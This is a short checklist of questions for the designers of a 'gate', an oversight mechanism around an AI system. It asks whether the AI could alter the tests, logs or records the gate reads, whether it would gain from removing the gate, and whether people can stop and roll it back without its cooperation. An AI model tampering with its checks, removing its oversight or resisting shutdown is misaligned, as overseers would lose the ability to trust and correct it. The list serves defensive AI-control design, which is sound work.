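- Can the system alter anything that the gate reads, such as definitions, test tasks, logs or the record of earlier attempts?
- By its own goals, how much would the system gain if the gate disappeared? If the answer is "a lot", the designers need to explain why it wouldn't try to remove it.
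- What do the different defences have in common? Two checkers with the same design, or three reviewers who read the same summary, may count as one.
- If the system is a neural network, which of its outputs does the library govern, and what limits the rest?
- Has a capable AI tried to break the gate, with a reward for succeeding, and did people outside the project set the rules of the test?
- Can people stop the system and restore an earlier version without its cooperation, and have they practised doing so?
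- Which good changes has the gate rejected, and what will the owners do when a competitor adopts them?
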